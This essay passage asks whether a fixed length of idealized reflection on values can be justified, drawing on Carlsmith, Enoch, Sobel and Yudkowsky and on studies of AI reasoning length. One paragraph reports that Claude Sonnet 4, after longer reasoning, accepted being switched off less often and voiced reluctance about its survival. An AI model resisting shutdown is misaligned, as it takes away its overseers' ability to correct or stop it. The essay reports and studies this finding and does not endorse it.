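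DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell more steeply, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but Gema and colleagues used a different method for this result. They let the model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Confusion may make a model reason for longer, so the extra length may not have caused its errors. Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers varied the requested budget, which makes length a more likely cause there.

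In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Showing the model the grades of 8 or 16 other students largely corrected this. Someone reflecting on her values in isolation may face a similar problem, since she can develop a plausible but mistaken idea for a long time without encountering anything that would correct it.

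The effects differed between tasks and models. OpenAI's o3 generally did better with more reasoning when the distraction was code. On logic puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy first rose with the requested budget, then fell, then recovered. Someone who compared only two budgets could have concluded that more reasoning helps or that it hurts, depending on which two they chose. These models all date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the exact figures are out of date, but the results are enough to refute the general claim that longer reasoning must bring a reasoner closer to the truth.

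The study also measured stated attitudes. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with the most. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% or 72%. In short answers, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its own survival, while in long ones it described reluctance and often questioned whether that reluctance was real.

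Gema and colleagues count the fall as a move toward less safe behavior, which is reasonable if the aim is a system that people can switch off, but it isn't an error in the way that miscounting two fruits is. The answer after longer reasoning could be a more careful report of what Sonnet 4 "really" prefers or an artifact of prolonged introspection, and we can't tell which from the percentages. The change was also unusual, since results on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy at all reasoning lengths.

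### Answers that settle early

Some model answers seem to settle almost as soon as the reasoning starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined how four models decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. After the first fifth of a model's reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Most later passages in which the model appeared to waver made no real difference to the decision. The paper concludes that the reasoning largely justified a decision the model had already reached.

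A process like this passes any test for stability, but that is little evidence for its answer. If the verdict was effectively fixed before the arguments appeared, ten times as many arguments might leave it unchanged, and we would have learned about the first reaction but very little about reflection. A better test would be to introduce a relevant new argument late in the process and see whether the decision can still change.

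*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closest to testing long-term reflection on values. Models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in 54 runs, nine per model. Some values remained stable despite large differences in the number of rewrites. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of the nine runs for every model. Safety was less uniform, since Grok, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 adopted it as a value, while Claude Sonnet never named it as one and treated it as a limit on behavior.

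This is some evidence that repeated revision doesn't necessarily disrupt a system's stated values. But all of these models learned from large amounts of human writing and were then trained further to be helpful, so the values they share at the end may reflect what they shared at the start. A model could also keep the word "honesty" through fifty rewrites while the behavior it stood for changed. The study used another language model to sort the values into themes, which makes such subtle shifts harder to detect.

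### From minutes to centuries

The largest budget in Gema and colleagues' experiments was 16,384 reasoning tokens. At roughly 80 words per 100 tokens, that is about 13,000 words, which a person could read in less than an hour. At the same speed, someone reading ten hours a day for a century would read about 5.5 billion words, more than 400,000 times as many. The human experiments cover an even smaller share of a century, unless we count the philosophers' years of training.

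Stable values over a short period are only weak evidence of stable values over a long one. Suppose a thousand people each reflect for an hour and none of them changes a basic value. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of change could be as high as 0.3% per hour, at 95% confidence. A century of ten-hour days contains 365,000 hours, so at that rate a person would change a basic value about 1,100 times. The same data fit a rate of zero. To lower the upper limit to one change per century, researchers would need to observe about 1.1 million hours of reflection without a single change.

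Even that calculation assumes a constant rate. A person may run out of new considerations, and then most of her changes would come early. Or she may need decades to understand some argument, and then no number of separate hours of reflection would reveal its effect.

We can't easily infer sensitivity over long periods from sensitivity over short ones either. If people judge a dilemma differently after eight seconds than after three minutes, it doesn't follow that they would judge it differently after a hundred years than after two hundred. The effect of hurry could disappear within a day. Long reflection also involves things that none of these experiments include, such as new relationships, cultures and discoveries, and opportunities for people to alter their own minds directly. These could bring people's views together or drive them apart, and it is hard to tell which from a study of trolley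 problems.

The short studies are more useful for testing assumptions meant to hold at any length. They count against assuming that more thought always improves an answer, or that an answer that feels settled no longer depends on the order of the arguments. They also suggest a better way to study budget sensitivity. Researchers could record a model's verdict at many points between a thousand tokens and several million, starting from the same state each time and presenting the same arguments in different orders. If the verdicts varied more with order than with length, extending the run would be a poor use of compute. If they still reversed at the longest lengths, nobody could reasonably assume that a larger budget had passed the last reversal.

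## Can any budget be justified without assuming the answer?

The evidence so far doesn't show a length of reflection after which people's answers stop changing, so anyone who sets a budget needs another reason for the number. That reason can't be that the number leads to the right values, because the reflection is supposed to find out what those are. If a designer compares the results of 50 years and 5,000 years and keeps the one she likes, she is choosing with her present values, which makes the reflection unnecessary.

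### Why not a billion years?

In 2021, Carlsmith imagined being told that what is valuable, relative to him, is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. No copy could take a step of reasoning unless another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. Carlsmith asked why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more levels of checking. He felt as if he were playing a game of naming the largest number.

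The time needed for checking alone grows very quickly. Ten copies live through a combined 10,000 subjective years. If their reasoning takes a million steps, checking those steps adds 10 billion years. If each check also contains a million steps that need checking, the total is about 10^16 years. Each further level multiplies the total by about a million, and the last level always goes unchecked.

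None of this is a problem for someone choosing a process for practical use, as Carlsmith says. A woman who asks three friends about the grief-removing drug before Friday doesn't have to explain why she didn't ask a fourth. That would take another evening, and asking three is better than asking nobody. The evidential reading also mostly avoids the problem, since a slightly imperfect guide may be good enough.

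Carlsmith criticizes the constitutive reading, which requires the reflection process to be the standard itself, not just to improve on a person's present judgment. A defender of this reading also can't reject a longer process for taking too much time, because nobody has to run it.

A defender might define value as whatever the ten copies conclude, so that they can't be mistaken and a longer process has nothing to correct. But the same definition would protect a single copy who thought for one minute. It also makes the copies' task circular. Suppose that something is good if they would judge it good in year 1,000, and that in year 999 one of them asks whether pleasure is good. Apparently she should predict their final judgment, but that judgment depends on what she and the others now decide. Carlsmith describes a similar loop for a person with full information, and he thinks she must at some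 point choose without trying to match anything. He allows that a definition based on desires may avoid the loop, because a desire can arise without anyone deciding to have it.

Some of Carlsmith's readers defended a more modest use of idealization. One would pass hard questions to a version of himself with a bit more time, who might pass them on again. He pointed out that people organize philosophy conferences because they expect to reach a better conclusion by thinking for longer. That expectation is a good reason to extend reflection each time, but it provides no reason to stop.

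Christiano, who had written the most detailed proposal for a very long run, replied that idealization is a useful heuristic about goodness but "doesn't really work as a definition". He thought it helps most when people are too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to think well. He hoped to proceed by small steps, with people at each step endorsing the next. But he expected this approach to lose its usefulness once a few steps had dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems. After that, people would face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about value itself. He also thought that even the simple early steps involve value judgments, because different ways of idealizing a person with conflicting desires could favor different desires.

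Another reader suggested treating idealization as a placeholder until someone works out what morality really is. Carlsmith once thought something similar, because idealizing seemed a sensible policy whichever theory of value was true. He has become more skeptical that "just do your idealization procedure" refers to anything well defined. Someone who uses idealization as a placeholder must still decide how long it should run, but they can choose a length on practical grounds and change it later.

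### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch had already asked the more basic question of why we should idealize at all. As Sobel recounts it, Enoch compares reflection to reading a watch. We charge the batteries and clean the mechanism because this makes the watch a better guide to the time. But if the time depended on the watch, whatever it showed would be right, and we wouldn't have that reason to maintain it.

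On the evidential reading, an extra century of reflection may bring a person closer to a truth about value that was there all along. On the constitutive reading, Enoch asks why anyone should want the extra reflection. He thinks people who ground value in desires have a natural reason to use actual desires, but actual desires give implausible results, as with a woman who longs to marry an incompatible sweetheart. Informed desires give more plausible results, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more than that in its favor.

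Enoch also considers an appeal to ordinary practice, in which people who are unsure whether something is good for them try to imagine it more fully. He replies that they do this because they believe they are tracking an independent fact, even if that belief is false.

Sobel offers a reason to idealize that he thinks Enoch overlooked. Idealizing gives a person an accurate view of what an option is like, and a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the option as it is. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavors, keep her equally hungry for each one, vary the order, and run the test double-blind so that nobody steers it toward a favorite. The test can be right or wrong about an independent fact, but that fact is how each flavor tastes to her, not which one she ought to prefer.

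This is the most promising way to justify a length without assuming the answer. One lick may be too little to tell what a flavor is like, and after two hundred flavors the taster may hardly notice the next. We can say both without knowing which flavor the taster will prefer. Applied to the drug, Sobel's reason suggests that the woman should reflect until she accurately understands what life without grief would be like, which is a stopping rule but not a fixed number.

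At step 100 the slow argument has had 63% of its effect, and by step 300 it will have had 95%. Under the rule, she should continue past step 100 if the added effect comes from a more accurate picture of a life without mourning. If she already pictures that life accurately and is only coming to give attachment more weight, Sobel's reason doesn't apply. The same steps could easily do both, and it may be impossible to separate the two effects.

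More experience can also make the picture less accurate. Sobel's own earlier objection to the perfectly informed judge was partly that, after experiencing a few first kisses, she can no longer find out what another first kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returned to the point that philosophers who ground normative facts in our responses rarely count all our actual responses. Anyone defending a reflection budget has to explain why the woman's response at step 200 should count and her response at step 100 shouldn't.

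Enoch did concede that a theory fares better if its defender admits that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, and proposes to revise that talk while keeping what is useful in it. In the case of color, even if being red consists in looking red to people, we can restrict the definition to normal viewers in good light, so that how a thing looks under a yellow streetlight doesn't have to count. But people share a fairly settled practice of checking colors in daylight, whereas they check values mostly by sleeping on a decision or talking to a friend. If those practices set the standard conditions for value, they support a budget of days or weeks better than one of a thousand years.

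### When all the long budgets agree

The main hope behind a very long run is that reflection converges, in which case a designer wouldn't have to defend an exact budget. This justification assumes a fact about how reflection goes, but not any particular values.

It still doesn't explain why long budgets should outrank short ones. In the opening drug example, the budgets below 110 steps agree with one another, just as the longer ones do. The evidential reading gives a reason to prefer the longer ones if more thought tends to be more accurate. On the constitutive reading, a defender could say that no later self rejects the verdict or, borrowing Sobel's point, that she understands the drug better by then. Both of these reasons already give her later attitudes more authority than her earlier ones.

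Long runs might also agree for a bad reason. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that in some imagined reflection procedures the outside world is on pause, with no one to lift out of poverty and no factory farms to shut down. Someone reflecting in those conditions may be less likely to build her life around stopping urgent wrongs, and more likely to care about keeping a future utopia on track. A run of a thousand years and a run of a million could agree because they share this feature. Carlsmith considers a stranger case, in which some idea takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. Looking at more long runs would only confirm the agreement.

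Another reader wanted to define value as whatever the members of a group, influencing one another, would all eventually agree on. He compared the members to cave dwellers who judge the time of day by the sun, their hunger or the behavior of animals. They might argue about which method is best, but people today mostly agree on how to measure time. This example fits the evidential reading better, because the sun moved the same way whatever the cave dwellers believed. That helps explain why their successors could agree, as with Enoch's watch.

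### Asking the person before or after

Perhaps the budget is the woman's to choose. The philosopher Bernard Williams justified idealization in a related way. According to Sobel, he thought that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. But that interest doesn't determine how long she should reflect. To settle on fifty years rather than five hundred, she needs a much more specific preference.

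Carlsmith doubts that most people have a definite plan for working out their values. The plan someone chose might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he had read some books. If we asked him which plan best represented him, his answer might depend on the same things. Someone torn between two budgets can't resolve the conflict by reflecting for the right length of time, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by using the best rule.

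Even a firm preference about the budget may not deserve priority over everything else she wants. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a coworker to fail and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, so although it seems natural to let the wish win, we need a reason to give a desire about desires more authority. We need a similar reason to give priority to a preference about budgets. Suppose the woman chooses fifty years and then learns that fifty years of reflection would end her devotion to her family. Letting her change the budget now would make the length of reflection depend on its result, but forbidding the change would stop her from correcting her original choice, even with the extra thought that reflection was meant to provide.

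Her choice has some force as consent. If the decision affects only her life and she picks the budget in advance, an AI that follows it is respecting her instructions. But it would be strange to conclude that the verdict she would reach after fifty years of reflection defines what is good for her, particularly if she chose fifty because it was a round number.

Asking her afterward tells us even less. At step 50 she favors the drug, so she can reasonably say that 50 steps led her to the truth. At step 200 she opposes it and says the same about 200 steps. Almost any budget could pass this test, because she would judge the process by the values it produced. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy to achieve, since someone who could brainwash you into maximizing paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

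Failing the test would be more informative. At step 105 her support for the drug is only +0.02 and still falling, and she might well complain that the budget was about to cut her off in the middle of an argument, which would be a reason to extend it. Requiring every later self to accept her verdict would strengthen the test, but this is the same as requiring that all longer budgets produce the same verdict.

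### A first budget that only chooses the next one

Yudkowsky tried to make the starting point matter less. The first version of the extrapolation is meant only to determine what solution people want, not to solve humanity's problems itself. That solution may be a better way of extrapolating, or something else. He calls this renormalization. The programmers' first attempt therefore has to work reasonably well, but it doesn't have to be right.

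In his account, a person can't ask what definition of "flongy" she would choose if she were flongier, because she has no definition to begin with. But rounds that start from her present self, like those in his definition of wisdom, can repeat until the answer stops changing.

Applied to length, let f(b) be the budget she would choose after reflecting for b years. Starting from some budget b₀, each round gives

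bₖ₊₁ = f(bₖ),

and the process settles if it reaches a budget b* with f(b*) = b*. Suppose that f(b) = 100 + b/10. If the designer starts with 1 year, the next budgets are about 100, 110 and 111. If he starts with 10,000, they are 1,100, 210 and 121. Both sequences approach 111.1 years, so his first number hardly matters.

Now suppose that people who have reflected for less than fifty years find it tedious and choose a new budget five years longer than half their present one. Those who have reflected for fifty years or more come to enjoy it and choose to double their budget, up to a maximum of 1,000 years. A starting budget of 49 years leads to 29.5, then about 20, and eventually settles at 10. A starting budget of 51 leads to 102, 204, 408, 816 and then 1,000. Both end points are stable, and the self at each one approves of it, but the designer's choice between 49 and 51 determines which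 one is reached.

Yudkowsky admits that this could happen. He writes that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors," though they might also converge. He suggests that the process could survey the possible starting and end points to see whether one obviously stands out. If several are acceptable by their own standards, he accepts that as long as people end up somewhere nice. He notes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also have a huge effect on humanity's future. This is sensible for an engineer who has to start somewhere, but "somewhere nice" is a value judgment, and the values reached at some of the possible end points might not support it.

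Renormalization helps most when the first round leaves later options open. Yudkowsky prefers to extrapolate humanity collectively first, because a collective process could later decide to grant individuals their separate wishes, while separate individuals couldn't easily redesign the whole arrangement. By the same reasoning, an AI can recover from a poor start if it uses fifty years of hypothetical reflection only to choose the next budget, but probably not if it reshapes the world according to the fifty-year answer.

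### A compromise people could accept

Fairness might also justify a budget. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial design. He imagines Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. If everyone could advise the programmers, but the programmers deleted each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it, only Dennis would tell them to listen to Dennis. People who disagree about values might therefore still agree on a general rule.

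Some choices are easy to make fairly because nobody knows whom they will favor. Yudkowsky, for example, jokes about rolling thirteen dice to set the AI's random seeds. If a budget were like a random seed, people could accept an arbitrary number without giving anything up.

People choosing a budget would probably favor the length they expect to support their existing views. Someone who expects long reflection to erode his religion will want a short budget, and a reformer who expects it to end factory farming will want a long one, so their disagreement about length is a disagreement about religion and animals. They would also need a method for compromising, and different methods can give very different budgets. If five people want 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years, the median is 100 years but the mean is about 2,222.

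The compromise works better if people accept it before anyone can predict which values it will favor. Yudkowsky thought rival AI projects could agree not to care if they didn't know whether they had anything to fight over. This ignorance may not last, because an AI that can estimate the result of reflection can also estimate how the result changes with the budget. People would have to fix the budget before they could ask an AI for these estimates.

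Agreement of this kind also assumes that people should have an equal say, and that someone has decided who counts. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. He acknowledges that if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. One correspondent was uncomfortable that nothing in the design ruled this out. Yudkowsky replied that programmers who ruled it out in advance would be taking over the world. Someone in that minority would have no reason to believe the outcome was good, even if the fairness of the procedure gave them a reason to accept it.

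### Drawing a line somewhere

A defender of a reflection budget can say that some number is necessary and that one reasonable number is as good as another, as with the voting age. Most countries let people vote at eighteen, although nobody becomes politically mature on a particular birthday. Seventeen or nineteen would probably work about as well, and few people think this makes the voting age illegitimate.

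The arbitrariness of the voting age is easy to tolerate for several reasons. We can state its purpose without first choosing an age. That purpose is roughly to enfranchise people able to make political decisions, which counts against both eight and forty-eight. A mistake of one year does little harm to any one person, because she will usually get to vote later. Legislatures can also change the age. Without a public rule, officials would have to test each voter's maturity, which would invite abuse.

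A time budget for an actual decision can be approximate and open to revision. If a hospital asks patients to wait a week before an irreversible operation, the wait only needs to be long enough for most people to think of serious objections. Six or eight days would also work, and the hospital can change the rule if too many patients regret their decisions.

The comparison with a voting age fails when the budget defines what is good. A law can make someone eligible to vote at midnight on her birthday because eligibility is a legal status, but what is good for the woman is not. If moving the budget by one step reverses what is good for her, its defender has no independent purpose that explains why the limit belongs on one side of that step.

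The defender could reply that "good for her" is simply vague, as "bald" is. Carlsmith thinks philosophers can be too insistent on exact definitions, since there are bald people even though nobody can say how many hairs they may have. But a man with no hair is clearly bald, whereas there may be no amount of reflection that is clearly enough. A minute is too short for most questions about how to live, but however long the reflection runs, someone can always propose another thousand years.

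### Averaging over every budget

A designer could give every budget some weight instead of picking a single length. Weights that shrink with length are one way to represent the declining trust that Carlsmith describes. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited time and can travel anywhere, make copies of itself and build a civilization. He is strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts early on, but he becomes less confident in their values as they become more alien.

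Exponential weights shrink by the same proportion with each extra step, so a single number, their mean m, describes them. In the opening two-argument example, the woman's average support for the drug is then

m/(m + 10) − 1.5m/(m + 100).

With a mean of 50 steps, her average support is 0.83 − 0.50, or +0.33, which favors the drug. It falls to +0.16 at a mean of 100, zero at 170, and −0.37 at 1,000. The designer now has to choose between means such as 165 and 175, which give opposite answers, instead of between 109 steps and 110. The change is smoother because her average support is close to zero at both means, but she must still either take the drug or not, and the drug is permanent.

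He also has to decide what to average. The calculation above averages the strength of her support. If he instead takes a weighted count of whether she supports or opposes the drug at each budget, the verdict changes at a mean of about 159. With a mean of 165, the count goes against the drug, while the average slightly favors it.

Equal weighting, which may look more neutral, requires a maximum budget, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to one. If the designer gives equal weight to all budgets up to a maximum and raises that maximum without limit, the early budgets count for less and less, and the vote ends up matching her final verdict, as on the limit view. Or he could give equal weight to each tenfold range, so that budgets from 1 to 10 steps together count as much as those from 1,000 to 10,000. The vote then favors the drug if the maximum is below about 12,000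 steps and opposes it if the maximum is higher. These schemes all treat budgets equally by some measure, but they give different verdicts on the drug.

Weights are easier to defend on the evidential reading. A doctor who combines several tests gives more weight to those with better records, and someone with evidence about how reliable different lengths of reflection are could do the same. Without an independent truth, there is no record of accuracy to consult. On either reading, averaging is safe when every choice of weights gives the same answer, as in the variant where the slow argument has a weight of only 0.5 and every weighted average favors the drug.

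### Which reasons hold up

Some of these justifications are circular because they rely on the values that the budget produces. Others replace the choice of a length with a similar choice elsewhere. The rest work if certain conditions hold.

| Reason for the budget | What it assumes | How far it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All large budgets give the same answer | Reflection converges, and later attitudes have more authority than earlier ones | Succeeds if both are true |
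| The person prefers it | Her preference about length outranks her other attitudes | Relocates the choice, but works as consent for her own affairs |
| The resulting self endorses it | The values that the budget produced | Begs the question |
| It only chooses a better procedure | Different starting budgets lead to the same end | Succeeds if they do, and otherwise relocates the choice |
| People accept it as fair | Everyone has an equal say and agrees before knowing who benefits | Succeeds as a reason to accept the result |
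| Some line is necessary | A decision is due, nearby lines work about as well, and people can move the line | Succeeds for practical rules, but not as a definition of value |
| Every budget gets some weight | A reason for those weights | Relocates the choice unless all reasonable weights agree |

The constitutive reading requires a reason that makes one answer authoritative, and only convergence, across long budgets or across starting points, comes close to providing one. Consent, fairness and the need to set a limit somewhere can all justify acting on a result without making it true. Sobel's accuracy test gives the constitutive reading more support than these do, because it can show that a person stopped before she understood her options, but it doesn't determine how she should weigh them once she understands them.

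Carlsmith stops looking for a process with final authority. He treats his possible selves as advisers and thinks that a person has to decide which to listen to, partly creating her values as she does so. One reader objected that a person can't decide this from a neutral position outside all the advisers, because she also has to "make peace" with the accidents that made her who she is. Another reader didn't see why the choice had to be non-arbitrary, given that people's basic desires and instincts are already arbitrary. Carlsmith accepted that some arbitrariness is unavoidable, but he thought that choosing a career still feels different from picking between two identical bales of hay. On this view, a person can adopt a fifty-year budget and take responsibility for it, but she can't cite the budget to prove that she chose well.
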